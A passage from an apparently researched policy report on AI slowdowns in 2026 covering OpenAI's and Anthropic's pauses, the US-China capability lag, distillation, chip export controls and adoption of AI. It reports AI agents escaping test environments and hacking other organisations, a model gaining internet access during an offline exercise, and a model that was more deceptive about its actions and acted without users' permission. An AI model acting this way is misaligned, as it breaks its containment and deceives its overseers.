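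The two weeks in the first row cover only part of OpenAI's slowdown that summer. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code and then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

On 7 August OpenAI added restrictions on an unreleased model called Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its safety rules. That level covers models that can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

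OpenAI announced the two-week pause after it had already ended, according to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). But much of the Astra work was still on hold, as was the largest reinforcement learning run OpenAI had ever planned. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure for the delay.

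Customers would hardly have noticed the pause. Liu (2026) reports in *急踩刹车，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that Altman said new models were still coming soon and that the pause would affect later ones. The next few releases would therefore not show most of its effect. OpenAI did release GPT-6 Astra, and within a month it was deciding whether to release a successor.

Some of the burden on research continues after training resumes. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the inference it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, OpenAI could do about a sixth less of the monitored work. If the overhead were permanent, it could eventually reduce research more than a two-week stop would, although more efficient monitoring would lower the overhead.

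OpenAI's second pause began after a research model gained limited internet access during an exercise that was supposed to be offline. The company first stopped that training run, then halted all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and retested the system, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

Some AI agents kept working on the repairs during OpenAI's 11-day pause. The company had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and then resumed training and internal use on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It now trains frontier models without live internet access.

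At around the same time, OpenAI separately decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which the pause did not cover. In tests, the model was more deceptive about its own actions than GPT-6 Astra and more often went ahead without asking users for permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026). OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base, so it kept much of the work behind the unreleased model.

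In November OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow the pace of its releases. It did not say by how much, and public benchmarks are too imprecise to measure the slowdown. At the recent pace of Epoch AI's index, losing 11 days of progress would lower the score by about 0.4 points, within the margins of error, and losing six weeks would lower it by about 1.6.

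### Anthropic's delay

Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on 30 November and said it was not a response to any security incident. The company wanted to better protect its model's parameters and improve alignment before starting the next pretraining run. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will wait longer if necessary. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

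Amodei expects Anthropic's continuing smaller-scale research to make up some of the lost time, but far from all of it. In the AI Futures Project's simulation, the lasting delay is only 2 to 3 days. No one can yet check either prediction because the pretraining run has not started.

Anthropic is also moving people, which could matter more than the date. Dozens of engineers have already left capability work for safety, security and monitoring teams, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). If they stay there, Anthropic loses some of its capability research for much longer than six weeks. How much depends on whether AI can take over the work they left.

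Outsiders have to trust Anthropic on most of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. The blog still accepts that something was postponed, because Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asks whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The prospectus is the stronger evidence, but it doesn't show how heavily the chips would otherwise have been used.

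These pauses also provide early evidence of how laboratories respond when a rival slows down. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reports that in August Altman called for shared safety standards across the industry and said OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began. Mowshowitz thought this gave Anthropic enough of a lead to hold back its own next models, and by late October Anthropic had chosen to delay pretraining.

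This sequence fits the theory that one company's caution makes it easier for others to be cautious, but it only weakly supports it, because both companies had other reasons to slow down. Anthropic had reported in July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, and both companies faced public pressure from their employees.

### Restricted access to Mythos

Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model but continued development. It held the model back in February 2026, then in April gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could secure their software before others had a model with similar abilities. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

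Anthropic's main concern was hacking. Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but found its practical advantage in discovering them less clear. Limited access gave the selected organisations about two months to prepare before the public release.

In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", a remark quoted by Tech Trenches. The company's caution may not explain all of the delay in releasing its models, since Representative Lieu says the Commerce Department also held up the domestic release of Mythos and Fable for a time.

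A smaller lead over rivals does not mean that Anthropic's own models improved more slowly. The acceleration METR measured at Anthropic covers the whole period when the company's researchers could use Mythos but the public could not.

The comparison shows that progress inside a company can be unusually rapid while public access is restricted. An earlier release would have brought in more revenue, though, and might have made progress even faster.

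### Why a long cap would be different

None of these restrictions made a leading developer pause training of stronger models for more than a few weeks. The longest delay, Meta's 18 months in the EU, affected where the company could offer a product. These results therefore can't be scaled up to estimate the effect of a cap that lasts for years.

A company that expects to resume training next month keeps its researchers and continues ordering chips. If the law capped training for five years, investors would probably fund fewer data centres and some researchers would leave the field, so each month of the cap could slow progress more than a month of voluntary pause. But developers would also have much longer to improve their algorithms, move work abroad or look for gaps in the rules, all of which would weaken the cap over time. The short pauses are too brief to show which effect would be larger.

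Companies also pause when it suits them. OpenAI paused after finding faults in its containment that it needed time to repair, and Anthropic paused just before an expensive training run. A legal deadline could arrive in the middle of such a run, when stopping would waste much more work. A compulsory pause would therefore probably cause greater losses than the voluntary ones did.

The pauses are better evidence that stopping is practical. OpenAI halted work on its most capable models, repaired its systems and restarted within 11 days. Anthropic postponed a major training run but kept offering the products that pay for its research. Forcing an unwilling company to pause would be harder, because a regulator would need to know which training runs were planned and whether they had stopped.

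US controls on exports of advanced chips have been in place since 2022, which makes them a closer match to a long compute cap, but they restrict China's developers and not the leading American ones.

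## How quickly capability spreads from leaders to followers

Chip controls affect developers behind the frontier, so evaluating the controls requires knowing how far behind those developers are and what keeps them from falling further back. The effect of rules on American laboratories also depends on how followers keep up. If followers get much of their progress from the leaders, slowing the leaders slows everyone. Otherwise, a country that slows down alone may lose its lead.

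### How far behind the followers are

The capability lag is the time a following developer takes to match what a leading developer has achieved. Epoch AI measures China's lag by taking the best Chinese score on its index each day and counting back to the last day when the best American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point as equal. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, 14 months after OpenAI released it.

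The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this a backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. A government would want to know the forward-looking gap before ordering a halt, but it can only be forecast, because it depends on the follower's future chips, researchers and help from AI. Even the backward-looking gap fluctuates, because developers release models weeks or months apart. For example, open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, which corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's index. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months, so closed models have probably improved faster than usual this year, or in a few large steps.

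Other recent estimates mostly fall between four and eight months, so a lag of roughly half a year is well supported. They disagree about whether the gap is widening, and no trend is well supported. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and saw the gap widening, while an index from the firm Artificial Analysis showed it holding steady. Britain's AI Security Institute saw it narrowing. According to NDTV, the institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch AI comparison that put one new Chinese model six to seven months behind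 Claude Opus 5.5, and suggested that the gap could grow to nine.

Release dates probably understate the American lead. American laboratories often hold their best models internally for months, while Chinese ones tend to rush theirs out. A December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk of what a US slowdown would do to China adds two months to the gap to account for this. Public benchmarks may also overstate the followers' abilities. DeepSeek presented V4 as roughly equal to current American models, but in CAISI's private tests it was closer to the older GPT-5.

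Some measures make the gap look much smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found a difference of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. But a small difference in score can represent many months of work. On Epoch AI's index at the end of 2025, the best Chinese model was about 6% below the best American one, and no Chinese model had yet passed o3, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

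### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation is the most debated channel. American developers now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower can avoid much of the expensive trial and error by training on the successful solutions that this work produces. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

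Chinese companies have collected far more material than that. Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that Anthropic had found three of them using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. In September Anthropic reported more than 180 million messages from five companies over five months. Distillation extends well beyond a few laboratories. For *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found companies selling software to automate distillation, with encouragement from Beijing.

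How much distillation helps is hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively concludes that it can let a developer approach frontier performance with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The student model can't be too small. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model, which scored 71.5% on a set of hard science questions, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored only 33.8%. Distilled models may also do worse outside the benchmarks their developers had in mind. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the effect of the distillation campaigns Anthropic disclosed as very mixed, and DeepSeek's part in them as quite small.

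American companies have started to restrict distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and look for accounts that seem to be harvesting it. Anthropic estimates that its measures have cut the data distillers obtain by 90 to 99%, at a possible cost of 5 to 7% of its revenue, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their users' conversations as training data.

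Coding will be the hardest area to protect. When a programmer uses Claude to write software, Claude's edits and commands have to appear on the programmer's machine, so they stay visible even if its reasoning is hidden. A follower can run tests to see which actions worked, then train on those. About 13 million of the first 16 million exchanges came from a MiniMax campaign focused on coding. A follower that catches up in coding also gets better help with its own AI research.

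Copying can take a follower only so far, because a student model learns only what its teacher can already do. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. One Chinese outlet paraphrased him as saying that distillation would keep narrowing the gap but make it difficult to pull ahead. Another report attributed the ban to fear of the White House.

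### Methods, data and theft

ChinaTalk uses the broad term "drafting" for the ways laboratories benefit from following a leader, after the cyclist who rides close behind another to save energy. A follower can read research papers, hire people who have worked at the frontier, or learn from a release that something is possible. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, several laboratories produced their own within months, sometimes using several times less training compute.

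Leaders also read what Chinese laboratories publish and adopt their efficiency improvements, so Epoch AI doubts that published methods do much to close the gap. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leader kept improving.

Followers benefit more clearly from falling prices. Frontier laboratories pay a premium for new datasets and for training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Suppliers often sell the same products to more buyers months later, at much lower prices. A laboratory that waited until the price had fallen to a tenth could buy the same datasets and environments as an otherwise identical rival and spend the savings on something else.

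Theft could transfer more at once than any of these channels, because a thief who copies a model's parameters has the finished model. The lag for that model would then fall to almost zero. Measured lags of around seven months suggest that this has not happened regularly, but they can't be used to predict whether it will.

### What 16 times the compute should buy

IFP has estimated how much of China's position depends on distillation. As ChinaTalk describes the calculation, the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, this should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. IFP then uses evidence such as DeepSeek's R1 experiments to estimate that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, or half.

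The figures fit a simple rule. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the advantage is worth 3.25 months:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which is two doublings. This cuts the leaders' effective computing advantage from 16-fold to fourfold, and their lead from 13 months to 6.5.

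This assumes that the past relationship between compute and capability continues, that compute keeps growing at similar rates in both countries, and that their researchers are about equally good at using it. The ratio is also uncertain, and IFP's August report put it at about 10. By the same rule, a tenfold advantage gives a lead of just under 11 months. Subtracting the measured lag would leave only about four months attributable to distillation. The 6.5 months may also include other benefits of following, since nobody can observe a Chinese AI industry that had no American models to learn from.

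Other estimates are similar or higher. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Anthropic's Chhabra estimates the current lead at six to nine months and says it might be around 18 months without distillation. Anthropic has an interest in a high estimate because it wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation of its models.

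### Chip controls as a brake on followers

US export controls are the longest test so far of whether regulation can slow AI developers by limiting their compute. They have limited China's production of chips much more than its access to them. According to IFP, restrictions on chip-making equipment have helped the United States produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but it has access to only about 10 times as much. Chinese companies narrow the gap with American chips. They buy some legally, get others from smugglers and rent many more in foreign data centres. IFP also says the US does not fully enforce its rules against foreign foundries making chips for Chinese front companies.

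Renting is the largest of these channels and was mostly legal. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. In a discussion published by the think tank CFR, Chris McGuire says that, according to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on banned American chips in Thailand.

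Enforcement of chip export controls seems to matter a great deal. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. In the autumn of 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Reuters then reported that the Chinese developer Zhipu had postponed model releases because it had less access to advanced chips. This is the most direct evidence that controls delay particular models, though it covers only one company over a few months.

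Critics point out that China has kept producing strong models under the export controls. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that controls can hardly stop a single training run but do slow a whole industry, which also needs chips for experiments and customers. IFP's rule also predicts a roughly steady lag if the compute ratio stays the same, and Epoch AI tentatively guesses that it has. Without controls, Chinese companies might have narrowed the gap. The AI Futures Project once estimated that the controls made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. A 60% higher price means 37.5% less compute per dollar, which by IFP's rule is worth about two months of lag, rather than the four months or so that 60% less compute would be worth.

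The other objection is that a shortage of computing power made Chinese developers more efficient. Persuasion's *How DeepSeek Rewrote the Rules of AI* makes this case, quoting the investor Kai-Fu Lee on how people with little computing power learn to build efficiently. DeepSeek did use much less compute than its rivals. Epoch AI roughly estimates that DeepSeek's R1 model took 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's o1 took ten times that. But DeepSeek built R1 later and could learn from o1's example, and most of the major innovations, including the transformer and reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of chips. Efficiency research also needs computing power for experiments. The shortage may have changed what Chinese researchers worked on, but it is unlikely to have made them faster overall.

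Over time, the controls may undermine themselves. Hass (2026), in *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, notes that they give Chinese policymakers a reason to build a chip industry that needs no foreign suppliers. Beijing seems to take this goal seriously. When Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026, Chinese officials told AI companies to hold off buying it, to protect domestic manufacturers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of trailing in AI models for about ten years while domestic chip production catches up.

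Export controls don't necessarily slow AI progress worldwide. American companies are short of chips, so they buy most of those that China cannot. The controls therefore slow the followers and may slightly speed up the leaders.

### If the United States slowed down alone

IFP's rule gives a rough idea of where the lead would eventually settle if American laboratories used less compute for research while Chinese ones carried on as before.

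| American research compute | Advantage over China | Lead without distillation | Lead with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Cut to a half | 8 to 1 | 9.75 months | 3.25 months |
| Cut to a quarter | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | None |
| Cut to a fifth | 3.2 to 1 | 5.5 months | None |

In the bottom two rows, Chinese laboratories catch up with American ones but do not overtake them, because they then have no stronger model to distil. They could pull ahead only through their own research, and American laboratories would still have several times as much compute for research.

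ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, expecting limits on compute, or on the use of AI in AI research, to shrink the US lead substantially but probably not eliminate it. The table supports this for a moderate cut. A cut to a fifth, which is about what the AI Futures Project's minimum shares would require, would erase the measured lead, leaving the US ahead only by the models its laboratories had not yet released. A permanent freeze would be riskier than a proportional cut. If American research compute stopped growing while China's doubled every year, even a 16 to 1 advantage would disappear in four years.

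If Chinese laboratories gain six months by following American ones closely, and the American laboratories delay each release by an extra six months, the Chinese laboratories have to learn from models that are six months older. ChinaTalk therefore argues that a delay would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it. American companies would lose some revenue, though not all of it would go to Chinese competitors. A release delay would not slow progress at the frontier, and the argument holds only if nobody steals the unreleased models.

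By IFP's numbers, a complete US halt would let China catch up in about 6.5 months if distillation remained as useful as it is now, and in about 13 months if it stopped helping immediately. The true figure is probably in between, plus a month or two for unreleased models. This agrees fairly well with the AI Futures Project, which doubts that the US could hold back alone for much more than a year. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead allows. He would still pause immediately, to gain time and show China that the US was serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed, he would resume development as slowly as the US could without falling behind.

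David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, draws the opposite conclusion from almost the same lead. With a lead of only six to nine months, he argues, "every month counts". Amodei accepts a weaker version, that American companies can slow down by no more than the length of their lead. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She also doubts that China's other strengths would let it overtake during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, for example, but it can't use the extra power for AI research without advanced chips. And of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

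Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a ninefold compute advantage matters more than a few months' lead in research, because compute is increasingly used to run AI researchers as well as experiments. A country that had slowed down could therefore use its chips to speed up again. He says this could go wrong if China pooled its compute while American companies kept theirs separate, if export controls failed during the slowdown, or if the US misjudged its lead.

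Automated research is the largest uncertainty in all these estimates, since IFP's rule comes from a period when people did most of the work. If AI starts to speed up its own development, American companies could use their extra compute to widen the gap, as Epoch AI expects. But a US ban on automated research would remove that advantage, and a Chinese laboratory with no such ban might then gain more than the table suggests. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that MiniMax already says one of its models assisted in its own training.

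### Falling costs and the reach of a limit

A limit on AI can also fail because more developers become able to reach it. The economist Robin Hanson makes this objection on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He estimates that the cost of having AI answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year over the past four years, with a range of threefold to thirtyfold. Regulators might begin with a handful of companies in the US and China, but to control the same capability they would soon have to cover many more companies and countries, and eventually ordinary computers as well as specialised chips.

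How soon a capability spreads depends heavily on how fast its cost falls. If a dangerous capability costs $1 billion today, then in four years it costs about $12 million at the slow end of Hanson's range, $100,000 at his central estimate and just over $1,000 at the fast end. His figures are for running models, though. The compute needed to train a model of a given capability seems to fall more slowly, perhaps threefold a year by the estimate Barnett cites. The number of people who can use a dangerous model may therefore grow much faster than the number who can build one.

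Regulators could avoid some of this by covering only the most powerful models at any given time. Hanson thinks this might work if the strongest systems are the only real danger. But if the rule holds back the leading developers, followers will keep catching up, and regulators will have to supervise each one that does. He concludes that lasting control would need something close to a world government.

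Hanson's argument is strongest against a permanent limit, because a regulator who wants two years for safety research must deal with far fewer developers than one who wants twenty. Hanson doubts that extra time would help, because he sees no sign of dramatic gains in controlling AI and thinks people mostly learn to control things by working with examples of them. One of his readers replies that much of the danger comes from mistakes made in haste, which even a short slowdown could prevent without any new discovery.

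### What open weights do to access and control

Open-weight releases shorten the process Hanson describes, because they let people use a capability without paying to develop it. Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, built its own coding model on a Chinese open-weight one and can charge much less than OpenAI or Anthropic. Nearly all leading Chinese models have been open-weight, so the Chinese lag also roughly measures how long the rest of the world waits for a free alternative. The largest models still need expensive servers, which most people would have to rent.

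Releasing a model's weights makes the model much harder to control later. The developer of a closed model can refuse a request, suspend an account or withdraw the model. After an open-weight release, users can remove the safeguards, and they still have their copies if a new law stops official downloads. A government could still regulate large data centres that run the model, but not every private machine.

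Restrictions on closed American models therefore give defenders limited time. IFP estimated in August that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which left about four months to strengthen computer security. It also estimated that AI's hacking abilities double about every five months, so defenders would have to repeat the effort with each new generation of models.

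The supply of open weights depends on a few companies whose policies can change. Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success with R1. Alibaba has moved towards closed releases, and Meta, once the best-known American advocate of open weights, planned to keep its next generation of models closed at first. If the leading Chinese laboratories closed their models, the lag for ordinary users could grow by months even if Chinese research did not slow.

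## How fast AI is adopted and whether use speeds up progress

People can have access to a model without using it or changing how they work. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) bases its forecast on this gap. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, and predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades even if models improve quickly. If this is right, widespread deployment will happen much more slowly than the pace of new releases suggests. Slow adoption could also slow progress at the frontier, because customers now pay for much of the research.

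### Why better models may not speed up adoption

Narayanan's World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, list obstacles at each of the four stages, from models to products to early use to adaptation. At the model stage, researchers tend to crowd into the same few methods. Products take time because a model that can do a task may not do it reliably. Passing the bar exam also doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's job, because lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. Early users have to learn what a tool is good for. Organisations, laws and social norms adapt last. Factories, for example, had to reorganise production to benefit from electricity.

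Most of these obstacles lie outside the model, so Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that better technical design cannot remove them. One of their examples is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Their forecast does not depend on AI progress stalling. When the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027* asked them what 2027 would look like, they said it would look much like 2025.

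They call this a median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. In the world they describe, AI is far more advanced than in 2025, but people and organisations remain in control, and a growing share of people's work is supervising AI.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Slow adoption does not protect anyone from criminals, who can misuse a model without reorganising a workplace. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore address misuse separately in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They oppose rules that act before anyone has demonstrated harm, burden toolmakers instead of the people who misuse the tools, or bypass normal lawmaking. They think restricting access gains a few months at most, because other developers match leading models within months. A government that wanted a longer delay would need licences and limits on open-weight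 models, and might end up controlling which research people can publish. A single breakthrough that made training cheaper could then defeat these controls while society was still unprepared.

Their alternative is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. It includes rewards for people who report software flaws, AI-assisted security testing for hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic biology. They point out that automated tools outperformed unaided people at finding software flaws years ago, and that these tools mainly helped defenders even though they were free to everyone.

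The weakness of this plan is that it depends on someone carrying it out. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that early internet attacks did serious damage before defences caught up, and that the US government has done little to build resilience against AI. They also accept that restricting access may help in the short run. A delay of a few months helps much more if defenders use the time, so restricting access and building resilience can support each other.

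The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but not their view of the risks. According to their summary of *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), he thinks AI is not a normal technology because dangerous abilities can emerge that even its developers did not foresee, and this could justify blocking some products. Their claim that risks arise when AI is deployed, and not when it is developed, is weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment hacked other companies.

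The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, objects that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor barely discuss recursive self-improvement. They reply that the outside obstacles would remain even if AI improved its own design, but concede that they are more likely to be wrong if it does. They also wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, a claim that is harder to defend given the AI-driven acceleration METR found at Anthropic. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but adoption data are a better way to test the essay's claims than its readers' motives.

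### How many firms and workers use AI

The main official survey in the United States asks firms every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Between 14 December 2025 and 3 May 2026, 17% to 20% of firms said yes, and 20% to 23% expected to use AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. It now asks about any business function, so a comparison across that date would exaggerate growth. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025 under the old wording. Growth has been much slower under the new wording, with no significant increase among firms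 with fewer than 20 employees.

| Who was asked | What counted as use | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 17–20% | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| US firms, weighted by employment | AI in any business function | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| US workers | Generative AI for work | 41% | November 2025 |
| US adults | Generative AI outside work | 50% | November 2025 |

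The second row comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which analyses extra questions in the same Census survey. The weighted figure is higher because large firms are more likely to use AI. The share using it is 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and 50 to 60% among very large firms in information, finance and professional services.

The last two rows come from a separate survey of individuals. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) shows use at work rising from 33% in August 2024 to 41% in November 2025, and use outside work rising from 36% to 50%. If only 32% of employment is in firms that report using AI, some of the 41% probably work for firms that report not using it. They may be using AI without their managers' knowledge, although the two surveys also differ in questions and samples.

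Firms may be adopting AI a little more slowly than they planned. In the winter, 22% of firms expected to be using it within six months, and by early May 19.8% were. By contrast, the Federal Reserve notes that around 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that actual use in June matched this.

### Trying AI and depending on it

These surveys count a firm as an AI user whether one employee asked a chatbot a question or the whole firm reorganised its work around AI. The Census Bureau's extra questions cover 15 business functions, such as marketing and human resources, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57% of the firms using AI use it in three or fewer of them.

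Adoption looks even lower when measured by hours of use. Narayanan's slides cite an estimate that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. If AI makes those hours a quarter more productive, productivity across the economy rises by 0.125 to 0.875%. These figures are now old, as is the one Narayanan and Kapoor cite, that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose reasoning models on a given day. Models have become far more useful since.

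Company accounts show much faster growth among heavy users. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the 12 months to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. Existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, while the share of US firms using AI rose by at most a few percentage points.

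Anthropic sells worldwide and may have taken customers from rivals, so the two trends are not strictly comparable. Still, the most likely explanation is that the amount of AI each user consumes is growing much faster than the number of users. This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since most firms have changed little. But it also means that a small group of customers can provide a lot of money for research long before the rest of the economy adapts. Five customers accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026).

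### How much of the delay comes from regulation

Regulation does not seem to be the main obstacle to AI adoption. In early May, 33.9% of firms in finance and insurance, a heavily regulated sector, used AI, compared with about 14% in retail, which has far fewer rules about how firms handle information. Large firms also seem much more likely to use AI than small ones, although they generally face more regulation. Differences in the kind of work, skills and money for new software explain these patterns better than regulation does.

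Cost has started to curb AI use, even among the most enthusiastic users. According to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026), companies are watching their AI bills more closely and limiting how much their engineers can spend. Meta and Microsoft, both very large Anthropic customers, have encouraged staff to use tools built in-house.

Regulation matters more for particular tasks, as in medicine. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors use AI, but their uses include transcribing dictated notes, which needs no special permission. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Doctors were free to do this, so the low figure probably reflects trust, habit and fear of malpractice claims more than any ban.

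Radiology suggests that AI's capability alone may not decide how medicine changes. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan concludes that a job may be more than a set of tasks that a machine can take over one by one.

Prescribing is different because the law reserves it for licensed professionals, so an AI system cannot prescribe on its own until a government allows it to, however good the system is. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the first state-approved programme in the US for AI to renew prescriptions. Doctronic's system questions patients and can send a renewal straight to the pharmacy for $4.

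Utah opened access in stages. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's account, explains that a physician had to verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the AI system could act alone, with a safety review of about 10% of its prescriptions. If it renewed 1,000 prescriptions in one class, people would check about 325, or about a third. At 10,000 renewals, they would check about 1,225, or 12%. Human supervision takes the most work per renewal at the start, when the state knows least about the risks, and much less once use has grown.

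The state also limited the risks. The AI Institute for Gastroenterology's *Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* describes a 12-month pilot, begun in October 2025, for refills of 30 to 90 days. The pilot excluded controlled substances and referred worrying cases to a clinician. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* notes that the authorization announced in January covered only medicines that patients were already taking. A pilot like this lets a regulator learn about harms through use while it can still reverse its decision.

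Loosening rules could therefore speed adoption considerably in tasks that the law reserves for people. It would have less effect on the many firms that are already allowed to use AI but have not started, or use it for only a few things. It would probably do little to raise frontier laboratories' income immediately, since much of that income comes from programming and office work that few AI rules restrict.

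### From customers to research

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing makes it possible to trace money from customers to research. The figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which estimated the last two rows from the company's accounts.

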